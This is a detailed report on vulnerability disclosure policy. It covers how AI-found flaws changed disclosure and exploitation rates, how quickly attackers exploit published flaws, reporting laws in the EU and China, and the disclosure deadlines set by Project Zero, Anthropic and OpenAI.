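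Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose by about 150%. The median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms were not clearing out old reports. Their own security teams went from publishing about four flaws a month per firm to about 32. When Mosk compared the firms with 26 large companies outside China, the rise was only about 40%. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 might have gained access after that, so it missed the months with the largest increases.

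Before the launch, attackers were already using about 1.2% of these firms' flaws on the day of publication. That share then fell by 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the other large companies. The fall doesn't show that defenders had started to find flaws before attackers did. When a firm finds a flaw by scanning its own code, it has not learned of it from an attack, so adding hundreds of such flaws lowers the share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. That number should have fallen if defenders were finding the flaws first, but it did not. Mosk thinks it could still fall later, since attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before April. With only about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year.

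Both before and after the launch, these firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months of publication, even though the firms' total disclosures rose by at least two thirds. If attackers had used the additional flaws as often as the earlier ones, the figure would have risen to nearly 11. A standard scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the additional flaws about as dangerous as the earlier ones, and researchers published exploit code for a similar share of them. The simplest explanation is that attackers had not found most of the additional flaws before the firms disclosed them, and did not start using them in the next three months. Mosk's counts are precise enough to rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise, and they cannot include a flaw that an attacker holds in reserve or uses without anyone noticing.

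The model also affected outside researchers, who had no access to it. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Mosk thinks they were responding to competition for the same flaws, which would be a sign that different searchers find the same ones. But part of the decline may continue a trend that began in 2025.

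Mosk acknowledges weaknesses in his comparison with Chinese firms. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese firms. Chinese law makes vendors report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish or share abroad. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after publication, whereas for the firms with access the median is the day of publication, so the comparison of exploitation within three months rests on just eight Chinese flaws. Because the programme has only 13 firms, Mosk calls the fall in the probability of exploitation "suggestive rather than established". He also has no data on whether users installed the fixes, so his results cover what firms found and repaired but not how safe their customers were.

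The study's timing also limits its use to a finder deciding how long to wait in 2027. It covers months when defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers mostly had weaker models. GLM 5.3 came out near the end of that period, after the comparison with large firms outside China had ended. The study also covers only disclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first month or so, while Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 additional disclosures a month. Most of the rest were still waiting for a fix or for publication, and it is unknown how many of them attackers have found by now.

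## How fast attackers use a flaw once they know of it

Attackers can learn of a flaw by finding it themselves, reading about it once someone publishes it, or working it out from the fix. How long users have before an attack depends heavily on which of these happened.

### Attackers who found the flaw first

Attackers who find a flaw first can exploit it until someone notices. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that had been attacked before they were made public. According to the summary in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), the attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. The sample is small, and it excludes attacks that left no trace in the records.

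Attackers exploit few flaws before a patch is available. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track such attacks at Google, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed attackers had developed with AI. The attackers had planned a wide-scale attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented by discovering the exploit.

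The average time from the release of a fix to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists. That is true of many flaws but not necessarily of the typical one, because a few attacks that began long before a fix can pull the average below zero. For example, the average would also be −7 days if nine flaws were first attacked five days after the fix and a tenth was attacked 115 days before it.

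In November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to calculate the time between the fix and the first evidence of attack for each flaw. They began with 3,758 flaws for which public catalogues and other reports contained evidence of exploitation, but only 590 of these had a dated fix. They excluded 135 because the exploitation date was a day when someone had added a large batch of flaws to a catalogue or database, and another 89 because they could not tell which date came first. The fix came before the first evidence of attack in 307 of the remaining 366 cases. In the other 59, it came afterwards, by a median of 7.6 days and a maximum of 489. The delay was no more than 30 days in 49 of those cases.

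### Why most of these dates are unreliable

The recorded dates are usually later than the events they stand for. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the exploitation date is the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and attacks may have begun long before. For 42 of them, the fix date is the day Red Hat, a Linux distributor, released its corrected package, but the original developers may have released theirs months earlier. A late exploitation date makes the gap look too short and a late fix date makes it look too long, so the true gap could be shorter or longer than 7.6 days.

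Catalogues also add old flaws in bulk. The American cybersecurity agency CISA listed 287 exploited flaws on 3 November 2021, when it opened its catalogue. In all, 1,041 of the exploitation dates in the CIRCL data fell on days of bulk additions like this.

Some exploitation dates were wrong. In a first run in late October, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one automated collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. These entries made up 40% of all exploitation dates. Removing them cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86, and the median wait for a fix from 39.5 days to 10.6. After further corrections and another week of data, the median wait was 7.6 days.

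The averages of 312 days and 7.6 days are compatible because they cover different periods. Bilge and Dumitras searched old records for when attacks had started, so their figure is largely time when only the attackers knew of the flaw. The CIRCL figure mostly starts when a catalogue listed the flaw, after somebody had noticed. It is close to the median of nine days from detection to patch that Mosk cites. A disclosure policy can shorten only the time after someone notices. To shorten the time before that, defenders have to find the flaw themselves or get better at detecting attacks.

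### From publication to attack

Once a flaw is public, attackers who did not know about it can start trying to exploit it. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, added 495 to it in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days from publication to the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.

Other companies report much shorter times. Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit between July and September 2026. Exploitation started three days after publication on average, and 71% of exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), which covers attacks on ordinary working servers, reports times in between.

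| Source of the data | Flaws counted | Time from publication to first evidence of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, reported by Pogorelec | 43, third quarter of 2026 | Average 3 days; 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| VulnCheck, reported by Garrity | 495, first half of 2026 | Median 80 days; 23% on or before publication day |
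| CIRCL, reported by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 attacked after publication, all years | Median 298 days |

The figures differ mostly because each group counts different flaws. VulnCheck and CIRCL include old flaws that attackers only recently began to use, or that were only recently added to a catalogue. A flaw from 2020 that enters a catalogue in 2026 counts as a delay of about six years. Rapid7's average could not be as low as three days if it included many of those. The Rapid7 and CrowdSec figures are the better guide for a finder about to publish a serious flaw in a widely used product.

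It is less clear that attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's median fell by a third, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were under attack within 31 days, a similar number to 2024 and 2025.

Public exploit code seems to remove most of the remaining delay. The security company CrowdStrike studied exploited flaws that had public exploit code and found that attackers used 91% of them within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). The sample includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't show how often published code leads to an attack.

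Attackers can start using a flaw the day after it is published. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. VulnCheck also put vulnerable copies online as decoys, and the first attacks on them arrived the next day. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, counted more than 1,000 attacks over the following weeks, all from 12 internet addresses, so a few attackers were evidently enough to put every exposed clinic at risk.

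### From the fix to an exploit

When a vendor releases a fix, it gives attackers something to study, even if the finder keeps the details of the flaw private. Anand, a firewall analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, says in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* that with a large language model "you can read a public patch and have a working exploit in 30 minutes". According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he thinks the 90-day deadline relied on attackers needing days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

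The half-hour figure comes from one experienced researcher, not an average over many flaws, and some fixes are harder to read than others. An attacker with a working exploit also still has to find exposed machines. But vendors and finders have to plan for the fastest capable attacker, so the case matters even if it is unusual.

Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the increase to flaws that were already public, not to a surge in zero-days. They suspect that attackers find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read announcements than to search for new flaws (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). A defender's AI agent had discovered one of the exploited flaws, in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using it within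 four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it by the seventh day.

Users therefore need to know on the day a fix is released that it is urgent. A vendor that describes the fix for a serious flaw as routine maintenance may mislead its customers more than it misleads attackers. How long to withhold the remaining details is a separate question.

### How few flaws attackers use

These times apply only to flaws that attackers eventually exploit, and most flaws are never exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded that year and 1,363 exploited ones, a ratio of about 1.4%. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and it fell because the number of recorded flaws grew much faster than the number of exploited ones.

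Cisco's security researchers similarly found that recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%. According to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. Flaws found with AI were not exploited unusually often. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

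The 1.4% is a rough ratio, not the probability that attackers will use a given flaw. The website Zero Day Clock shows the two counts side by side but deliberately does not divide one by the other. Many of the flaws that catalogues list in 2026 date from earlier years, and the number of recorded flaws has multiplied partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers for them. Attackers have also had little time to exploit recent flaws. Catalogues also miss attacks. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of those had reached CISA's list.

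The ratio could also rise if exploits become cheap enough. OpenAI had an AI system audit the Linux kernel in a controlled setting, and each working exploit cost an average of $359 to develop, or $1,279 including the rest of the work. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* as a reason why attacks that once weren't worth the effort might become so. In their simulated game, defenders with a limited budget do best by starting with flaws already known to be exploited if exploits are expensive to develop, and with the flaws that could do the most damage if exploits are cheap. The costs in the game are invented, so the results can't show which situation defenders are in now.

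The low ratio means that the publication date makes little difference for most flaws, because nobody will attack them whatever the date. For the few that attackers want, a day or two can matter a great deal. A finder who has evidence of an actual attack knows that a flaw is one of those few. Without such evidence, the finder can still make a reasonable guess from what an attack would require. Of Rapid7's 43 exploited flaws, 34 could be used without logging in and without any action by the victim.

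### When attackers already know

The usual argument for secrecy reverses when attackers are already using a flaw. In the worked example, a 90-day wait exposed users for 2.4 days on average when rediscovery was slow. If attackers have the flaw from the first day, the same wait exposes users for all 90. Secrecy then helps the attackers most, because their victims don't know what to look for. Publishing before the fix adds no days of exposure and lets some users protect themselves.

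Even when some attackers already know of a flaw, secrecy still keeps others from using it. At least two groups were using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day before Microsoft released fixes in July 2025, and at least three more began using it afterward, Help Net Security reports. The surge in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras measured after disclosure is further evidence of this. Active exploitation is therefore a strong reason to warn users at once, a much weaker reason to publish technical details, and no reason to publish exploit code.

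In May 2013, Google asked vendors to act within seven days on critical flaws under active attack, instead of the 60 days it usually recommended. It acknowledged that a week might be too short for some vendors to update a product, but thought it was long enough to publish advice on workarounds. If seven days passed with neither a fix nor advice, Google would support researchers who published the details so that users could protect themselves. Project Zero later applied the same seven-day limit to flaws it found under attack, with up to three extra days if the vendor asked for them.

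Seven days is the deadline for acting, and there is seldom a good reason to use all of them. A vendor can describe a workaround on the day it learns of the attacks. It can also publish signs of attack, such as the addresses attackers connect from, the files they leave behind and traces in server logs. These help users find out whether someone has already broken in, which a fix cannot do. For the same reason, CISA's June 2026 directive requires federal agencies, in the worst cases, to fix the flaw within three days and also examine the system for signs of an earlier break-in, Cornelißen writes.

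Signs of attack lose value quickly because attackers change their addresses and files once they realise that defenders know them. Victims' evidence disappears too, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, and by then the logs showing how they got in were gone. If a vendor waits 90 days to announce that attackers are using a flaw, some customers will be unable to tell whether they were victims.

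Researchers should first publish the name of the affected product, the fact that it is being attacked, the signs to look for and any workaround, because these help users immediately and give a new attacker fairly little information. Technical details can wait until there is a fix, unless users need them to protect themselves.

### Laws that set reporting times

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this practice a legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in their product is being actively exploited. Within 72 hours of learning this, they must also report the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any measures users can take. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io briefing published before the duty began, sets out both deadlines. A final report is due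 within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The Act separately requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. These duties fall on the manufacturer, not the finder, but a finder who sends the manufacturer reliable evidence of an attack will usually start the time limit for reporting.

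China's two-day reporting rule, in force since September 2021, is broader because it also covers flaws that no one has exploited. In December 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which receives the reports, suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An engineer at the company had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, and the company had told the American foundation that maintains Log4j but had not promptly told the ministry.

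Such reporting duties create lists of flaws that may have no fix yet, and anyone who steals a list gets every flaw on it. In October 2023, while the European law was still a draft, about 50 security experts objected to it in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to the list, that the list would tempt attackers, and that the agencies might use the flaws for spying. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only once a fix or workaround was available.

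In 2015 Mozilla announced that an intruder had broken into the private section of its bug database and had probably used a flaw described there to attack Firefox users. The evidence that governments misuse flaw reports is weaker. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's reporting rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state hackers, but the timing alone cannot prove that.

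Both dangers are greater under the Chinese rule, because it gives the state flaws that no attacker may yet know of. The European list contains only flaws that somebody is already using, and neither of the first two reports has to include enough detail to reproduce them. A thief could still learn where to look and tell attackers who didn't know. The final Act allows a national team to delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional cases, which reduces the number of copies, though the team still holds the original.

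## Disclosure deadlines and what they do to vendors

Reporting laws govern when manufacturers notify officials about a flaw. More often, the finder sets the date by which a vendor tries to fix it, by giving the vendor a disclosure deadline. In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic announced within three days of each other that they would cut their deadlines from 90 days to as few as 30.

### How a deadline works

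A finder who sets a deadline threatens to publish but hopes the vendor will fix the flaw first. In every report until November 2026, Project Zero warned the vendor that it would publish the technical details on day 90 if there was no fix by then. A late vendor risked public blame and attacks on its customers.

When a deadline expires, Project Zero unlocks the report in its public issue tracker. The report often includes code that demonstrates the flaw, though turning that code into a real attack normally takes a lot more work. Under the rules before November, a vendor gained nothing by refusing to fix a flaw, because Project Zero would treat the report as an ordinary bug and publish it with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero found that vendors judged its reports more carefully as a result.

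The threat to publish works only if vendors believe it. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, so vendors have good reason to take its dates seriously. They have had less reason to believe Anthropic, which acknowledged in November that it had not published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and plans to start publishing the overdue reports in January 2027.

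Publishing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it may harm users. Project Zero has argued that it rarely does, because a single flaw is usually only one part of the chain an attacker needs, and anyone able to build the rest could have found a different flaw. It added that vendors usually release a fix soon after missing a deadline. This argument was stronger when exploits took a lot of work to write and few vendors were late. AI has made exploits much easier to write, and more vendors will probably miss a shorter deadline. Silvanovich now accepts that delaying publication still has some short-term benefit.

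### Whether vendors fix flaws faster

The best-known measurement comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If that daily chance stayed constant, a patch that would have taken 50 days on average would take about 20.

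*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 blog post, reexamined data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and his co-authors had shared, and found a less clear answer. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch flaws that were already public. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most serious flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones.

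The post seems to interpret its results backwards. In its type of statistical model, a positive coefficient means that a patch arrives sooner, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. Unless the variable is mislabelled, the model shows that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. The estimated effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model explains little of the variation in patch times. These results show that the answer depends heavily on which flaws became public and why, but they don't overturn the finding of Arora and colleagues.

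Both analyses measure what vendors do after publication, but a deadline is meant to make them act before it. Project Zero's record is more relevant. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some were never released.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero set a 90-day deadline for 1,927 flaws, not counting reports that vendors rejected. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during a 14-day grace period, which they could request if a fix was nearly ready. Project Zero published the other 60 (3%) without a fix. In 2015 Google reported that vendors had met the deadline for 95% of the 73 flaws reported and fixed since the previous October. That figure is less reliable because it left out flaws still waiting for a fix, which included the slowest cases.

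Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, found that the average time to a fix also fell, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Over a longer period, one vendor's response time improved by 40%, and another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

None of this proves that the deadline made vendors faster. Project Zero had no comparison group, its researchers changed targets from year to year, and vendors may have been fixing bugs faster no matter who reported them. Schoen warns that vendors may treat the team's reports as a special case because they trust them and know that publication will follow. If so, the threat of publication works, but it may delay fixes for bugs that other people report. Project Zero has acknowledged that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

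For 75 flaws in open-source browsers in Schoen's data, developers took nine days on average to put a fix in the public code and another 37 days to release it to users. The average total was 30 days for Chrome, 38 for Firefox and 73 for WebKit, the software underneath Apple's browser. AI can help write a patch, but it does less to shorten the wait for the next scheduled release. Whether vendors like these can meet a 30-day deadline depends mainly on how often they can ship updates.

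### Project Zero's fixed day

Under its new "Full X" rule, Project Zero publishes each report X days after sending it to the vendor, whether the vendor fixed the flaw on day 5 or has not fixed it at all. X is now 90 and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Flaws under attack keep their seven-day deadline. Project Zero may also publish early if someone else has revealed the details or if the vendor asks.

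Project Zero's grace period no longer exists. If vendors had behaved the same way without it between 2015 and 2025, Project Zero would have published about 15% of the flaws before a fix was available, instead of 3%. Many vendors would presumably have worked faster, but those with fixed release dates might have struggled to do so. Project Zero introduced the grace period partly because one vendor's monthly update was due two days after a deadline.

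Rediscovery and faster exploits are reasons for a shorter deadline, but Silvanovich gives a separate, practical reason for publishing every flaw after the same number of days. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. This was hardest when the affected code was not public or did not go directly to users, and it is getting harder as vendors try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. With several new flaws a week in some products, the team no longer has time for these discussions. A fixed publication day makes them unnecessary and lets both sides automate the process. Project Zero will still say whether a flaw has been fixed, but this won't affect when it publishes.

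The rule has a precedent in Willis (2020), which set out a policy of making reports public on day 90 by default, even if the fix came earlier, though vendors could still ask for the grace period. A fixed day rewards vendors for being quick, because an earlier fix gives their customers more time to install it before the details appear. Under the "90 + 30" rule that followed in 2021, a vendor that fixed a flaw on day 10 brought publication forward to day 40, which left its customers 30 days. Under the present rule they have 80.

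### Naming the vendor and product early

Project Zero also continues the notices it began in July 2025, which give the vendor, product and dates soon after each report. They are meant to shorten a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip, long before phone makers include the fix in their own updates. The phones' owners remain at risk until they do.

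Phone makers can learn from the public notice that a fix may be coming and ask the chip maker about it. Project Zero normally refuses requests to share the report with them privately, because it has found that sharing reports under embargo makes leaks more likely and slows the release of patches. A public notice also lets outsiders measure how long a fix takes to reach users, and it puts more pressure on the vendor because anyone can see the deadline approaching.

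Willis expected the notices to draw attention to unfixed flaws. He conceded that they would be a nuisance for vendors whose products are not part of anyone else's, but such vendors accounted for a minority of Project Zero's cases. He argued that the notices would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details or exploit code. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings.

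A product's name is probably more useful to attackers now than it was in July 2025, because they can use an AI model to search that product for flaws cheaply. But Project Zero mostly studies software that attackers already have strong reason to examine. When it reports several flaws a week in the same product, attackers learn very little from one more notice.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines and OpenAI's open-ended policy

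Anthropic's new deadlines, which apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, are 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a vendor that is making progress ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer the first report within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator. Until now it has waited 30 days.

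Besides the rise in rediscovery, Anthropic points to faster repairs. The 90-day deadline was based on people writing the fixes, but models can now help, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's models would find more flaws, and more complex ones. The company thought these might need closer collaboration and more time to fix, so it left its timelines open-ended. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), in the version dated 22 September, states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines". OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent.

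OpenAI can publish without consent in several situations, including when there is credible evidence of attacks, when the vendor is unreachable or has not worked diligently on a fix, and when publication is essential to protect the public interest. A vendor that ignores OpenAI therefore still risks publication, but it doesn't know when. The lack of a fixed date is easier on a maintainer who is working hard on a difficult fix, but it puts less pressure on one who is not, because no particular day of delay has a clear consequence.

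A recent case shows the advantages of each approach. The security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published in October 2026, describes about two months of work on this and a second flaw. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while companies such as Cloudflare helped to prepare protections before the announcement. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through. But another security company, Wiz, had independently found both flaws, which is what Anthropic fears will happen during a long embargo. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan based on the PHP work, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

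### When the details appear

The policies can set very different disclosure dates for the same flaw. The table shows when full technical details would appear if a vendor fixed the flaw 10, 28 or 50 days after the private report.

| Policy | Fixed on day 10 | Fixed on day 28 | Fixed on day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 40 | Day 58 | Day 80 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
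| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Anthropic, flaws reported before 2027 | Day 55 | Day 73 | Day 95 |
| Anthropic, high and critical flaws reported from 2027 | Day 40 | Day 58 | Day 80, with some details on day 30 |
| Anthropic, other flaws reported from 2027 | Day 40 | Day 58 | Day 80, with some details on day 45 |
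| OpenAI | No set day | No set day | No set day |

Anthropic aims to share details when the patch comes out or the deadline passes, whichever is first, but generally waits until 30 days after the patch to publish full technical details. Its policy is unclear about how much it will reveal if the deadline passes without a patch. The table assumes that the 30-day wait still applies and that the vendor gets no extension.

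When a vendor fixes a flaw quickly, Project Zero's current rule keeps the details private longer than any of the other dated policies. This is odd for a team that sees little point in secrecy once a fix is out. Even with a 60-day deadline, it will publish the details of a flaw fixed on day 10 almost three weeks later than Anthropic would. Its practice won't match its argument until 2028. From then on, its policy will differ most from the others when fixes are slow. If a vendor needs 50 days, Project Zero will publish everything 20 days before users can install the fix.

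### Whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines

Project Zero ignores severity when setting disclosure dates because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may reasonably leave minor flaws unfixed, but a vendor's severity rating will not change the date, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. If it did, vendors would have a reason to dispute the rating of every report, and Project Zero would have to negotiate again, which it wants to avoid.

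Anthropic has not explained why it allows 15 more days for less serious flaws, but the extra time is probably meant to let maintainers who cannot fix everything at once start with the most dangerous flaws. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. A maintainer could therefore rate a serious flaw as moderate to get more time, but would gain only 15 days, and none if Anthropic has credible evidence of attacks.

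The two rules differ less than they seem to, because the two finders report different kinds of flaws. Project Zero puts a flaw in its tracker only if it is substantially severe and has a demonstrated effect on security, so most of its reports would probably fall under Anthropic's 30-day deadline. Anthropic's policy also covers the minor flaws that its tools find. Sorting reports by severity is worth an occasional argument over a rating when a finder sends a small project many reports of mixed importance, but it achieves little when a finder reports only serious flaws.

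### Whether to withhold details after a fix

Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait because attackers can now work out the flaw from the fix. Silvanovich adds that waiting can give users a false sense of secrecy. The team had already argued that withholding details hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can spend days studying a patch for a popular product, but a company that depends on hundreds of products can't do that for each of them. Project Zero reports that defenders want more information about the risks they face. They can use technical details to check that a fix works, decide how urgently to install it and set up temporary protections.

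Anthropic still waits before publishing details, though it is cutting the wait from 45 days to 30. The wait is meant to give users time to install the fix before detailed instructions for an attack are public. Anthropic may publish sooner if the details are already known or would help stop attacks in progress, and later if the fix is unusually hard to install or affects unusually many users.

The disagreement over whether to delay publishing details after a fix is released depends on how many attackers need those details. The most capable attackers can work out an exploit from the fix alone, so the delay doesn't stop them. It can stop people who would copy a published exploit but couldn't write their own. AI is shrinking that group, so the delay becomes less useful each year.

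The wait is hardest to defend for open-source software, which makes up much of Anthropic's work. Anyone can read the corrected code, often before users can install it. In Schoen's data, fixes for WebKit were public for an average of 61 days before Apple released them to users. Firefox's developers held back their security fixes to shorten this period. Project Zero considers publishing a fix in the source code usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw.

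Exploit code saves even a capable attacker some work. When the fix comes out, a finder could describe the flaw so that defenders can test and prioritise the fix, but hold back working exploit code for another month. Anthropic's policy allows this, since it delays only the full technical details.

### Vendors' objections to a sudden change

Before setting its new dates, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. According to Silvanovich, they worried most that users would be harmed if the team published unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that a short deadline would make them prioritize Project Zero's reports over more severe flaws from other sources. Some vendors that could not meet the deadline might also stop trying.

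A deadline gives a vendor less reason to hurry when the vendor cannot meet it. A vendor that needs 70 days to release a patch has a strong reason to save 10 days if the deadline is 60. If the deadline is 30, saving 10 days will not prevent publication. Publication may still make the vendor work faster, as Arora and colleagues found, but attackers can read the details before the patch is ready.

Project Zero is responding by shortening the deadline in steps. Vendors had 81 days' notice of the 60-day deadline and have nearly 14 months to prepare for the 30-day one. Silvanovich calls the schedule "challenging but realistic". Judging by fix times from 2019 to 2021, which averaged 61 days overall, many vendors could meet the 60-day deadline. The 30-day deadline is much harder. Of the eight vendors that Schoen listed separately, only Linux averaged less than 30 days. Google averaged 44, Apple 69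 and Microsoft 83.

Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly update schedule was partly to blame. If someone reports a flaw two weeks before a monthly release and the fix isn't ready in time, the next release comes at least six weeks after the report. To meet a 30-day deadline, the vendor would then have to release a separate update or protect its users in some other way. The fix times are also five years old, and AI may have made vendors faster since.

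A gradual schedule does little to address the worry that Project Zero's reports will displace more serious ones. The team hopes that vendors will improve their processes enough to fix all reported flaws quickly. It has also encouraged other researchers to set deadlines, expecting vendors to go back to ranking flaws by impact once most reports have a deadline. Anthropic's change is a step in that direction. But a vendor with more reports than it can handle in 30 days will still have to choose which deadlines to miss.

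Anthropic is making its change in one step, with 46 days' notice. Its first 30-day deadlines will expire on 31 January 2027, two days before Project Zero moves to 60-day deadlines. Vendors that hear from both will face 30-day deadlines from Anthropic almost a year before Project Zero imposes its own. But they can ask Anthropic for 14 more days, which Project Zero no longer allows.

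## Flaws that cannot be fixed quickly

Some repairs take longer than 30 or even 90 days however hard the vendor works. The product may be difficult to change, several companies may have to prepare their fixes together, or the maintainers may have more reports than they can handle. A deadline does little to speed up such repairs. When to publish then depends more on what users can do in the meantime and how long the flaw is likely to stay secret.

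### Hardware, protocols and infrastructure

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of computer processors. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can detect those traces by timing its own memory reads and use them to infer data it isn't permitted to read. Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory to ordinary programs, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre made other programs leak their data, and it worked on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

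Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the three companies on 1 June 2017. Nobody could replace every processor in use, so the chip makers worked with the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services on software changes to reduce the danger. They planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than four months after the usual 90-day deadline.

Meltdown stayed secret until shortly before its planned disclosure. Linux developers had to write their defence against it in public, and outsiders wondered why such a large change was going in so quickly. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD chips did not need the change, which gave readers a clue to the flaw. On 2 January the technology news site The Register reported that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. Project Zero and the other finders published the next day, 216 days after Horn's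 report.

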